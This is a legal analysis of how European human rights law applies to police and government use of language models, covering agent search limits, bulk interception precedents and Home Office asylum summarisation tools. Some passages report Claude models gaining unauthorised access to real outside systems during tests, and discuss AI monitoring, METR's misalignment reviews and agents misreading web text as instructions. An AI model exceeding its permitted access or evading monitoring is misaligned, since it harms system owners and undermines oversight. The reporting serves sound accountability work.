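A policy can restrict whom an agent starts with much more easily than whom it finds on the way. If it starts with ten suspects, and each person has 50 contacts who don't overlap, it reaches 500 people by following one link and 25,000 by following two. A rule that it may follow only one link without asking an officer would therefore do more to limit who is searched than a careful definition of "suspect". The German judges similarly said that limiting the number of automatic matching steps makes a search less intrusive.

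The "where" question is harder to answer than it was for cameras. A facial recognition van affects the people who walk down a particular street, but a web search can reach anyone with a photograph online, including people in other countries. The German judges treated a connection to the internet as an aggravating factor because it brings in so much data. The police could publish a list of permitted websites, but a list that included a large social network would exclude very few people.

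A rule about data has to name the sources. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the directive allowed checks against "relevant databases", which the CJEU found too imprecise. The court narrowed the phrase to databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for. A policy that let an agent consult "relevant sources" would invite the same objection. The policy would also need to cover what the software reads, not only what it displays. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) is a submission by a German hackers' association in the pending Hesse case. It cites journalists who found that after the 2023 judgment Hesse went on feeding the same data into its platform and only hid some of the results from officers.

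The rules about tools are probably the most dependable, because they work even if no one can predict the model's behaviour. If the agent's account has no access to custody images, the agent cannot open them, however it plans its work. The German judges also insisted that technical and organisational measures, as well as legal prohibitions, limit access. But some tools are themselves general-purpose. An agent with a web browser could fill in a form or send a message, and it might mistake text on a page for an instruction.

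Inferences are the hardest to control. The passenger directive prohibits criteria based on race, religion, political opinions and several other characteristics, and the CJEU read this as covering neutral criteria that disadvantage people with those characteristics. A police policy could prohibit the same criteria, but a model could rely on a neighbourhood or a style of dress without this appearing in its answer, and the detective would see only a plausible list of names. Requiring the agent to cite a record for every statement would help detectives check facts, but it would not show them why the agent chose those records.

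As written, the imaginary policy should fail. "To support investigations" excludes no more than the catch-all category that caused the South Wales watchlist rules to fail. The policy would have a fair chance under Lord Sumption's test if the force limited the agent to burglary and more serious offences, to two named databases and to one link, and prohibited rankings and web access. The agent's scope would then no longer depend on what each detective chose to ask.

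### Open-ended purposes

A police force that wants to do something new with ordinary software usually has to buy or build something, which takes time and produces contracts and impact assessments that somebody may object to. With a general-purpose model, an officer only has to type a different prompt. The system's uses can therefore expand without anyone deciding to expand them, and a policy that was accurate when written can become misleading within weeks.

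A broad description of the purpose does little to prevent this, as Hesse found at the 2022 hearing. The judges asked how the police could tell whether a piece of data in the case files was relevant enough to analyse. The interior ministry answered that, from a criminological point of view, one could never rule out that data might matter, and that nobody who appeared in the files was "uninvolved". That answer would justify analysing everything, and it becomes more plausible as the software gets better at finding unexpected connections.

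Oswald and colleagues want the law to regulate activities and purposes rather than a closed list of technologies, which would need revision almost as soon as it came into force. Their definition of the regulated activities includes searching, inference, prediction and decision-making. That breadth suits a law for deciding which tools need regulating, since a police force could not escape it by buying a new product, but it would be far too wide to define what officers may do. They deal with this by sorting activities into risk levels and requiring an independent regulator to approve the riskiest in advance. For a general-purpose model, somebody would have to assign each new kind of request to a level before an officer made it.

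### Silent changes

Kurz and colleagues argue that in Hesse the real intrusion depends on the software's configuration, training and updates and on the supplier's decisions, and hardly at all on the statute. Two programs that work in fundamentally different ways could both comply with it. The law allows "significant changes" to the platform if the head of the authority or a delegate orders them, and the state's data protection commissioner must have a chance to comment first. But it is unclear who decides whether an update is significant, and a few lines of code can make a large difference. Palantir, the supplier, advertises continuous updates and sends its own staff to maintain the system.

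Testing has not kept up with changes to the software. In 2023 a research institute examined Bavaria's version at a cost of €430,000. The examination covered a single point in time and did not measure error rates, and Kurz and colleagues think the versions now in use very likely differ significantly from the one examined. They ask for a record of which version was running, in which configuration, at any given time. Without one, an officer who has to justify an old search may be unable to reproduce it.

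They also claim that today's language models cannot meet Hesse's requirement of reliable and largely error-free methods, because they make too many errors and their results are hard to reproduce. The objection about errors will weaken as models improve, but the one about reproducibility may last longer, since a model that is accurate on average can still name different people when an officer repeats a question after an update.

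A police force may not know what it has bought. Police officers told Oswald and colleagues about suppliers who repackage ordinary language models as bespoke products without disclosing how they work. Such a supplier could replace the underlying model overnight, and the force's policy, which names the product, would still look correct. An independent body like the one proposed in JUSTICE's *AI in policing* could help by setting mandatory technical standards in statutory codes and helping forces test tools against them.

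No court has decided whether a supplier's update can make a deployment's rules inadequate. The worry in *Malone* was that officials could rewrite their own rules, but here a supplier can change how the power works in practice while every official follows the same rules. The CJEU excluded systems that change their criteria without human intervention or review. An update probably falls outside that exclusion, since the supplier's engineers intervene and may review the results. The French Constitutional Council asked for control and validation by the authority responsible for the processing, and an update the authority never examined would not meet that requirement.

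The French version fits the quality of law test better, because the test concerns limits on the state's power and a supplier's engineers owe the public no explanation. But it places a heavy burden on the authority. A police force could insist on keeping one version of the model, but it would miss improvements and security fixes, and suppliers eventually withdraw old models. It could instead run each new model version on, say, 200 closed investigations and compare the names that the old and new versions produce. A large difference would be a reason to treat the update as a new deployment that needs fresh approval. A small difference would be weaker evidence that the update doesn't need it, because closed investigations mostly contain people the police already had reason to look at.

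## Which safeguards are enough when a model does the searching and reading

Police who cannot predict how a model will answer a question can still decide who may use it, which records it may open and who checks the results. On 25 May 2021, the Strasbourg Court set out what such controls require in two cases about intelligence agencies that collected messages in bulk and left most of the sorting to computers. Neither case concerned a language model, but they are the closest the Court has come to setting rules for machines that search everyone's messages to find those of a few people.

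### The British and Swedish systems

Internet traffic crosses borders mainly through undersea cables, which carry about 100,000 channels known as bearers. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, tapped a small share of them. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights described GCHQ's two main systems. The first compared traffic with a list of "simple selectors", such as the email address of a known target, and discarded whatever did not match. The second covered fewer bearers. It discarded the material least likely to be useful, ran complex queries on the rest and produced an index. Analysts could open only what was on the index.

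The judges found three fundamental faults. A government minister, rather than a body independent of the executive, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not have to state which categories of selector GCHQ would use. An analyst could add a selector tied to an identifiable person after writing down a reason, without anyone checking the reason first. The judges also criticised the certificates that described what analysts could examine, because they used phrases as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

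An independent commissioner supervised the system effectively, and anyone who suspected interception could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialised court. The Court still held that these later checks did not make up for the missing earlier ones. This weakens the case of an authority that hopes to justify an AI deployment mainly by promising audits.

Sweden came closer to passing. A special court authorised its interception in advance, and the authorisation could cover categories of selectors. A lower chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in 2018, as reported by IRIS Merlin, but the Grand Chamber reversed that result in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) because of three faults late in the process. Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. Officials did not have to consider people's privacy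 before passing intelligence to foreign partners. The inspectorate that supervised the interception also handled complaints about it, without giving reasons for its decisions. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2021), Sweden could arguably fix all three.

### Intrusion that grows by stages

The British government argued that the only moment that really mattered was when the system selected a message for an analyst to examine. The Court instead described four stages: the agency intercepts messages and keeps them briefly, computers apply selectors to them, analysts examine what the selectors find, and the agency stores, uses or shares the result. Article 8 applies at every stage. The interference is slight if the agency discards the messages immediately, and it grows as the process continues. *Not So Grand* (Information Law and Policy Centre, 2021) notes that the lower chamber had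 treated access to the data as a separate, further interference, whereas the Grand Chamber treated interference as increasing along a single scale.

The Court calls the safeguards end-to-end because they must cover every stage of the operation. Each stage requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality. An independent body, which need not be a judge, must authorise the operation at the outset, when the agency defines its object and scope. Independent bodies must also supervise the operation while it runs and review it afterwards.

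The rising scale fits a system in which analysts are scarce. If an analyst could read 300 short messages an hour, a million messages would take more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A parliamentary committee found that GCHQ did not have the capacity to read everything it could collect. This shortage protected everyone whose messages were not worth an analyst's time, although no rule required that protection. A language model removes the shortage, so written rules would have to provide the protection instead.

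### A model that reads everything

Suppose a model reads every message an agency intercepts and writes a short note on anything that seems relevant, and an analyst sees only the notes. It is not obvious which of the four stages the model's work belongs to.

One answer is that a model selects messages better than a keyword search does, and that machine reading is a light intrusion because no person sees the messages. The British government made a similar argument about its own computers in *Big Brother Watch*. It said that copying a message, holding it for a few days in an "amorphous soup" of data and searching it by machine infringed the sender's rights only minimally. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal gave weight to near-instant deletion, which supports this argument. A model that understood the messages could even improve privacy by leaving out the film reviews and adverts for bath products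 that analysts get from a search for the word "bomb".

The other answer is that the model moves the most intrusive stage to the start and applies it to everybody. The Strasbourg Court has held that storing material can be an interference even if only a computer can interpret it. It also said that the need for safeguards is highest where information about a particular person "will be analysed" or an analyst examines the content of messages. Either is enough, and a model can satisfy the first without any analyst. *Bulk Surveillance* (Ní Loideáin, 2021) discusses the argument that only human examination engages Article 8 and the reply that technical advances make bulk systems more invasive.

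The judgment does not settle the matter, because the Court also described the third stage as the point where an analyst first examines the material. The judges had no reason to consider a machine that could do an analyst's job. But they added that the stages would not always be distinct or come in the same order, which would allow a court to classify a step by what it does.

On that approach, the second answer seems better whenever the model produces new information about an identifiable person that somebody can keep or act on. A model that notes that a woman is short of money and thinking of leaving her husband has done what an analyst does, and the note can harm her even if no official ever opens the original message. A model that only rejects and deletes messages is closer to a selector, which leaves nothing behind when it finds no match and deletes the message. No court has ruled on this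 yet.

Under the British system, GCHQ could not issue an intelligence report about a message unless an analyst had viewed the message. An agency loses this safeguard if its analysts see only a model's summaries, which may leave out a joke or attribute a remark to the wrong person in a group chat. It could restore the safeguard by requiring officers to open the original before they act on a summary.

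A model that reads everything also reads journalists' messages to their sources and lawyers' messages to their clients. Voorhoof (2021) notes that the United Kingdom violated Article 10 as well as Article 8, because its rules did not protect journalists' sources. The Court wanted a judge or similar independent body to approve in advance any search intended to find confidential journalistic material. A model has to read a message to recognise it as confidential, so an agency could not keep it from reading such messages by telling it to skip them. The useful rule would therefore govern what the model may report.

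### Access to everybody's data

Two Russian cases concern the access that makes this kind of reading possible. In *Roman Zakharov*, mobile phone operators had to install equipment that let the security service listen to any call. Officers needed a judge's authorisation but did not have to show it to the operator or anyone else, and the rules prohibited logging interceptions. The Strasbourg Court considered such a system particularly prone to abuse. Without a log, supervisors could not discover interceptions that a judge had not authorised. The supervisors were prosecutors, whose offices also approved investigators' requests for interception, so they were checking their own decisions.

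A police force creates similar access when it gives an AI agent a permanent login to its whole database. The force's policy may limit the agent to files relevant to the case, but the login opens all of them. *Zakharov* suggests issuing access for one investigation at a time and having the database check the authorisation before it releases anything.

*Podchasov* shows how state access to messages can harm people whom nobody suspects. The Russian security service wanted the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt the messages of a few users suspected of terrorism. Telegram answered that, for chats only the sender and recipient can read, this would mean weakening the encryption for all its users. The Court held that a duty with that effect was disproportionate.

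The same reasoning would count against a law that made messaging services run a model on every phone to read messages before encryption and report suspicious ones. It might also apply when a police force copies its entire archive to a supplier's servers so that a model can search it for one investigation, because the copying exposes everybody in the archive to the risk of a leak. This objection concerns whether the copying is necessary, so clearer rules about how it is done would not answer it.

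### The eight matters

In *Big Brother Watch* the Court listed eight matters that domestic law must define clearly. It wrote the list for secret bulk interception, and a court would not apply it mechanically to a benefits office. But in *Glukhin*, a case on facial recognition, the Court looked for several of the same matters.

| What the law must define | In an AI deployment | Closest existing practice in Britain |
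|---|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising interception | Permitted purposes and tasks | The Met's three use cases for facial recognition. Good enough to copy |
| When a person's messages may be intercepted | Whose records the model may open | Watchlist categories. They cover the people sought, but not the people the model reads about on the way |
| Procedure for authorisation | Who approves the deployment and each new kind of task | A judge's approval of bulk interception warrants. For facial recognition, the police approve themselves |
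| Selecting, examining and using material | Prompts, searches and summaries | GCHQ's written reason for every selector, if somebody checks it first |
| Passing material to others | Sending data to the model's supplier | Written contracts, which data protection law requires. They rarely involve independent control |
| Duration, storage and destruction | Deletion of copies, prompts and summaries | The Met's automatic deletion of unmatched faces and 24-hour limit on watchlists |
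| Independent supervision | An inspector who can read the logs | The inspection of interception warrants. Nothing equivalent for language models |
| Independent review afterwards | A body that hears people who cannot prove that a model read their file | The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, for covert powers only |

The Court accepted the broad British grounds for interception because it assesses a system as a whole, and strong guarantees can compensate for wide grounds. An authority might therefore be able to state its purpose in fairly general terms if its other controls are strict. It should not rely on one strong control to make up for the lack of another, since good supervision did not make up for the British system's lack of independent authorisation.

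The rules on selectors transfer best to prompts. A prompt that names someone, such as a request for every message in which a particular man mentions money, works like an email address on GCHQ's list. Under *Big Brother Watch*, a second person, who could work for the same agency, would have to check the reason for the prompt separately and objectively before the search ran. A prompt that names nobody, such as a request for signs that a group is planning a burglary, is closer to a complex query, for which the authorisation need only specify the category. The Court required no more than that because it accepted the British and Dutch governments' argument that listing selectors in the authorisation would seriously restrict the effectiveness of bulk interception.

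An agent complicates this because it writes its own searches. A detective may ask one question, and the agent may run sixty searches to answer it, twenty of them on named people. If the detective has to justify each search, the agent saves little time. If the model writes the justifications, they will all be fluent, so the checker will learn little from them. In 2016 the British commissioner was impressed by the quality of the statements analysts wrote to justify their selectors, but those statements were evidence of care partly because a person had to spend time on each one. The one-link rule for agents would be easier to enforce than a requirement to justify every search.

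The Court's conditions for sharing intercepted material with foreign states are a reasonable starting point for suppliers. The law must set out when a transfer may happen, and the recipient must store the material securely and restrict further disclosure. Especially confidential material needs extra protection, and an independent body should have control over transfers. A supplier may want to keep prompts to improve its product, and one based abroad may have to obey its own government. The contract should forbid keeping prompts for that purpose, but it can do little about a foreign government's demands unless the police force runs the model on its own machines.

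The British government told the Court that it deleted most material much sooner than its public code required. The Court wanted those shorter periods in published rules. A deletion setting that only the system's administrator can see would attract the same criticism.

Deletion also conflicts with supervision. Sweden lost partly because it had no clear rule for destroying some of its material, and Russia lost partly because nobody could keep a log. A force could do both by quickly deleting copied messages and unused summaries while keeping a record of who asked what and why, which model version they used, and which files it opened. Prompts often contain names and allegations, however, so the log would itself be a sensitive database, which the investigators who use the model should not be able to browse.

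### What a person checking the output can catch

Many public bodies promise that a person will review whatever a model produces. This review catches irrelevant results much better than it catches omissions. If a model reads 200,000 messages from a seized phone and gives a detective 40, the detective can easily tell which of the 40 are irrelevant. But the detective cannot tell from those 40 what the model missed, which may include the message that clears the suspect.

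The force could look for omissions by reading a random sample of the other 199,960 messages. If the detective reads 300 and finds nothing important, the force can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unreported messages, or about 2,000, are important. To be equally confident that there are fewer than 20, the detective would have to read about 30,000 and again find nothing important. A quicker test is to plant messages whose importance the force already knows and count how many the model reports, although this tests only the kinds of message that somebody thought to plant.

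Anthropic had a similar problem with its own records in 2026. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration connected the tests to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator.

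The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The episode supports keeping records, since nobody could have found the January incident without the transcripts. It gives less support for using a model as the only reviewer, because preparation for an outsider's visit exposed the gap, seven months after the event.

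Monitoring may also get harder. Developers commonly use one AI agent to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### What outside evaluators can catch

The best recent evidence on external review comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It shows what outsiders can find out when a developer controls the evidence. It concerns whether models could cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging their developer's work. It does not measure how often a model misreads a police file, so an authority could not rely on it to show that its own deployment was accurate.

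Access varied widely within a year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a separate review, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that the company sent on 3 March.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. The report included Claude's review of the assessment. METR gave its opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called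 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outside reviewers found weaknesses that Anthropic's published conclusion did not convey. But their review was relatively light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication, though it made no redactions and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

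Two November publications draw on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers mostly cannot check why the evaluators reached their conclusions.

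Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access close to that of its own risk assessors, and that it could not veto the analysis they publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too small and too closely tied to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

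The British interception commissioner had to have held high judicial office, and a statute obliged every official concerned to hand over whatever documents the commissioner needed. In 2016 the commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants, equivalent to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. Agencies had two months to report what they had done about its recommendations. METR's access, by contrast, depends on an agreement with the company it evaluates. Work done under such an agreement can still be valuable, as the October and November reviews were, but a state could not present it as the independent supervision that the Strasbourg Court requires.

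### Where current deployments fall short

Independent authorisation is the most obvious gap. *Bridges* did not require it, so an authority that openly uses a narrow tool may not need it. A police force that lets a model read intercepted messages in bulk has a much weaker case for going without it, and searches of seized phones fall somewhere in between. Nothing published suggests that the Home Office's planned watchdog for facial recognition would approve deployments in advance. If Parliament extended its remit, the watchdog could approve the purpose, the databases and the categories of prompt without seeing each question. Approval could also expire, as British bulk interception warrants did after six months, or three for serious crime. The agency had to show what the interception had achieved before a minister renewed the warrant.

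Records are easier to fix. The database should make its own log of every file it releases, because an agent's report of which files it opened may be wrong. The force should keep the model's answer with the log, so that an inspector can compare the agent's account with what the database released. A supervisor with full legal powers would have nothing to inspect without these records.

The lack of review after the event is the hardest gap to close, because people rarely know that a model has read about them. The Strasbourg Court does not require the state to notify people if anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to an independent body that gives reasons and can make binding orders to stop the surveillance and destroy the data. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal provides this remedy for covert powers. Someone who suspects that a model has misread their benefit claim has to use the ordinary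 courts or the Information Commissioner, and first has to find out that the department uses a model at all. A background paper by staff of the European Court of Human Rights notes that in 2020 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called on states to keep a register of every AI application in the public sector. Claimants could use a register to find out that the model exists, but a tribunal would need the logs to establish whether it had read a particular claimant's file and what it had written about them.

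## A worked case: language models in UK asylum decisions

Home Office caseworkers now use two language model tools when deciding asylum claims in the UK. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. The government has announced both tools, and neither is used for secret surveillance, so they resemble the AI that most public bodies are likely to use more closely than a wiretap does.

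Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and caseworkers use them in every asylum decision, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, but it dates from 2024 and is no longer a frontier one. The search tool reached all decision-makers in July 2025. The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

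The caseworker who decides a claim may not have conducted the interview. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the caseworker first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the claimant has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant returns. If a woman mentions on page 38 of her interview transcript that the police took her brother away from a meeting they had both attended, a summary might leave this out, even though it matters to both questions.

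### What the Home Office measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that ran between May and December 2024 in four of the department's decision-making units.

| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers using the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Cases logged | 334 with the tool, 95 without | 270 with the tool, 214 without |
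| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete | No direct measurement |
| Users' confidence | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |
| Survey responses behind those figures | 26 | 39 |

The confidence figures come from very few people. The 5% who lacked confidence in the search tool's accuracy were two of 39 users, and the 23% for the summarisation tool were probably six of 26. The figures also measure only what users believed, and a caseworker who never compared the tool's answer with the original country note could be confident in a wrong answer.

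The 9% is a better measurement, but it is easy to misread because technical specialists checked every summary and removed the bad ones before caseworkers saw any. The pilot's finding that the tool had no effect on the quality of decisions therefore applies to caseworkers who saw only checked summaries. In April 2026 an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers in live use. The answer from the minister, Alex Norris, published on Parallel Parliament, mentioned general quality checks and a planned feedback system, but no check of summaries before use.

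Later figures look worse than the pilot's. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department checked 203 live summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The department has not published its marking form, so a "fail" may not mean the same as it did in the pilot. Open Rights Group also reports a higher error rate than in the pilot, and says that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

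The finding on decision quality is also weak because the samples were small. Officials reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar proportions passed. According to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*, only 52% of decisions met the department's own standards in internal checks in 2024. When about half of decisions pass, a comparison of 334 cases with 95 cannot reliably distinguish a change of less than about 11 percentage points from chance. The officials reviewed only some of those cases, so the smallest change they could reliably detect was larger than that.

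The same source reports that the National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of decisions it sampled from the year to May 2025. The Home Office could argue that caseworkers who make this many errors unaided might do better with an imperfect summary. To test this, it would have to compare decisions made with unchecked summaries to decisions made without summaries, and it has published no such comparison.

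### The barristers' opinion

In March 2026 the campaigners published a joint legal opinion they had commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* is advice to a client, written from public information, and the Home Office has had no chance to answer it in court.

The barristers begin their legal analysis with Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Before the UK removes someone, it must examine independently and rigorously whether that person would face such treatment. The barristers accept that AI can assist in this assessment if a human makes the decision and proper safeguards exist. But they think the assessment would probably not be rigorous enough if the tools create a risk that caseworkers will overlook important facts and no safeguards reduce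 that risk.

The barristers' public law arguments concern how officials reached their decisions. The department had to make adequate inquiries before adopting the tools, and the barristers think this meant measuring errors, bias and the effect on decisions, and considering alternatives. Caseworkers also have to consider everything material. A caseworker who relies on a summary instead of the transcript may miss relevant evidence or refuse a claim because of a factual mistake. The barristers don't argue that caseworkers have let the tools decide for them, because the public evidence suggests the tools only assist.

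The data protection argument is simpler. An interview summary contains personal data, often about someone's religion, politics or sexuality, so the law requires it to be accurate and gives that person rights to see and correct it. The law has an exemption for immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it would apply here.

Their equality argument is the weakest. They say they cannot be satisfied that the Home Office has met its duty to consider the effects on different groups, because it has not published its equality assessments. The Home Office says that it completed the assessments and that they show compliance, but concedes that the summarisation pilot was too small to test fully for different outcomes across all groups.

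The barristers also compared the tools with the UK AI Playbook, guidance the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. They concluded that the department was either not following it or giving serious cause for concern. They found no explanation of what counted as an accurate summary or how accurate a summary had to be. The summaries did not refer back to the transcript, which made them hard to check. Nothing published indicated that the department had considered simpler options.

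The barristers think the Playbook as a whole probably does not bind the department directly, but they expect courts to use it when judging whether officials acted reasonably and fairly. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, Norris told Parliament that the department follows government guidance but that the pilots predated the Playbook. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) treats this as confirmation that the department did not follow the Playbook. Norris did not say that, but the answer omits the full rollout of both tools, which came after the Playbook.

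The opinion mentions the quality of law only in a footnote about live facial recognition. The barristers did not apply the requirement to the asylum tools, so the argument that follows is not theirs.

### Whether Article 8 applies

The government's best answer under Article 8 is that the tools cause no separate interference. Claimants tell their story so that the Home Office can assess it, caseworkers have always taken notes, and a summary is a kind of note. In *Malone*, by contrast, the Post Office collected records for billing and then gave them to the police.

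Interference is usually easy to show. The summarisation tool creates a new document about an identified person. That document may be wrong, and an official may act on it. A court would probably find an interference, though a much milder one than a wiretap.

The search tool is different because it summarises notes about countries. A caseworker could type in details of a claim, and the department logs the questions, but an ordinary question, such as how a country's police treat gay men, does not identify anyone. Ordinary use therefore probably never engages the quality of law test under Article 8, even though a wrong answer could harm the claimant as much as a wrong summary.

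The worst outcome for a claimant is return to a country where they face torture. That falls under Article 3, which allows no interference and so has no requirement that interference be in accordance with the law. In an asylum case, the claimant therefore relies on the duty of rigorous assessment for safety and on the quality of law test for privacy. This may explain why the barristers concentrated on Article 3.

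### Rules a claimant can read

The summarisation tool has some basis in domestic law. Statutes and the Immigration Rules govern how the Home Office decides claims, and data protection law regulates what it does with the transcripts. As in *Bridges*, this basis does not require a statute that mentions the technology.

Rules about the tool itself are harder to find. The department has refused to publish the prompt, the standing instruction that tells the model how to summarise an interview. According to Open Rights Group, the department has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form. In April, Norris said on Parallel Parliament that the search tool had no standard operating procedure, although caseworkers had received training.

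The department could reply that it has an easy answer to the "who" question from *Bridges*. If the tool summarises every claimant's interview, no official chooses whose interview the model processes, and that matters a great deal on Lord Sumption's narrow version of the test.

The discretion lies in the prompt instead. An instruction to summarise "the basis of the claim" could produce a different document from one that also asks for every mention of violence, arrest or family members. Whoever writes the prompt influences what a busy caseworker notices about thousands of people, and could presumably change the prompt overnight. In *Malone*, the Court objected to powers whose essential elements officials alone could rewrite, and in *Silver* it did not count unpublished instructions to prison governors as accessible law.

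On 8 June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold information about the evaluation of the pilots, under freedom of information exemptions for policy-making and for information received in confidence. A department can lawfully refuse to publish a rule and still fail on accessibility, because the people who need to read the rule still cannot do so.

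On the published record, the summarisation tool would probably fail the quality of law test if a court found an interference. The Home Office could fix much of this by publishing a short policy that specifies what a summary must cover, who may change the prompt, how long the department keeps summaries and what checks it makes.

### A human decides, and appeals remain

The Home Office's standard reply is that people make the decisions. A spokesperson said "AI will not decide asylum claims" in response to the barristers' opinion, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. Norris said in April that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checkers ask whether the decision-maker considered every document. The Immigration Rules also require caseworkers to consider all relevant facts, so a published rule does tie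 caseworkers to the source material.

Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original. This can be true even if caseworkers read the transcript, because they could read the summary and then the transcript without comparing the two. That would do little harm if they read the transcript carefully.

The barristers doubt that caseworkers read everything in full, because they would save little time if they did. The pilot figures do not settle this. The average time spent reviewing a transcript fell by 23 minutes, or 32%, from about 72 minutes to 49. Caseworkers may have read faster because the summary helped them see what to look for, or they may have skimmed. They also reported their own times, which makes it even harder to tell.

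The department could make the reading rule easier to follow and to enforce. The designers left transcript references out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some users complained. If each sentence of a summary cited a transcript paragraph, a caseworker could check it in seconds. References would not show what the summary had left out, so the software could also record whether the caseworker had opened the whole transcript before deciding.

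Ministers have relied on the caseworker more than on appeals in their published answers, but the right of appeal may be their stronger argument. Someone whom the Home Office refuses asylum can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge can hear the claimant and read the transcript without ever seeing the summary. The barristers themselves count a robust appeals process among the safeguards that could satisfy Article 3. (The government plans to replace the present system with an independent appeals body.)

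An appeal can correct one decision, however, but the judge does not examine the tool. If the model regularly left out a certain kind of detail, a hundred judges might each allow one appeal without anyone noticing the pattern. An appeal also does not help a claimant who objects to how their data was handled rather than to the outcome.

### How the three views would judge the tools

People who think that existing law and published policy are enough could defend the summarisation tool if it had a published policy, as the Met's cameras do. Without one, the tool probably fails the test even on their view. Its defenders could still argue that a summary is an internal note, and that nobody expects published rules on how civil servants take notes. That argument depends on caseworkers actually reading the transcripts.

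Those who want dedicated legislation would also find that the tool fails the quality of law test, and would not trust the department to fix this through its own policy. A middle course in asylum cases would be to add a rule on AI summaries to the Immigration Rules. This would not need a new Act, but ministers must lay changes to the Rules before Parliament, which can reject them. The planned legislation on facial recognition would probably not cover the tool.

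Critics who think the test is too lenient would ask why the department needs generated summaries at all. The barristers suggest an index of the transcript paragraphs that describe, say, torture. An index can miss a paragraph, but it directs the caseworker to the claimant's own words rather than a new account of the claimant's life. If it saved 15 of the 23 minutes, the extra risk of a generated summary would be hard to justify.

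The financial saving may also be small. The barristers cite a report in *The Times* that put the cost of an asylum appeal at about £4,000. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £40, saving 23 minutes is worth about £15, and one additional appeal in every 260 cases would cancel that saving.

### What has changed since March 2026

The summarisation tool went live about a month after the opinion came out. In April, ministers said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that they intended to publish updated equality assessments once the tool was fully operational. Illingworth lists these assessments among the documents still unpublished in late October. According to a wider study of AI in the immigration system, announced in Open Rights Group's *New report*, officials routinely invoke national security to refuse information requests.

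The borders and immigration inspector may examine the tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the inspector asked the campaigners for more information while choosing next year's topics, but would not confirm an inspection. In 2025, the inspector found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied. An inspection would provide some of the independent supervision that the Strasbourg Court looks for, although the inspector can only make recommendations.

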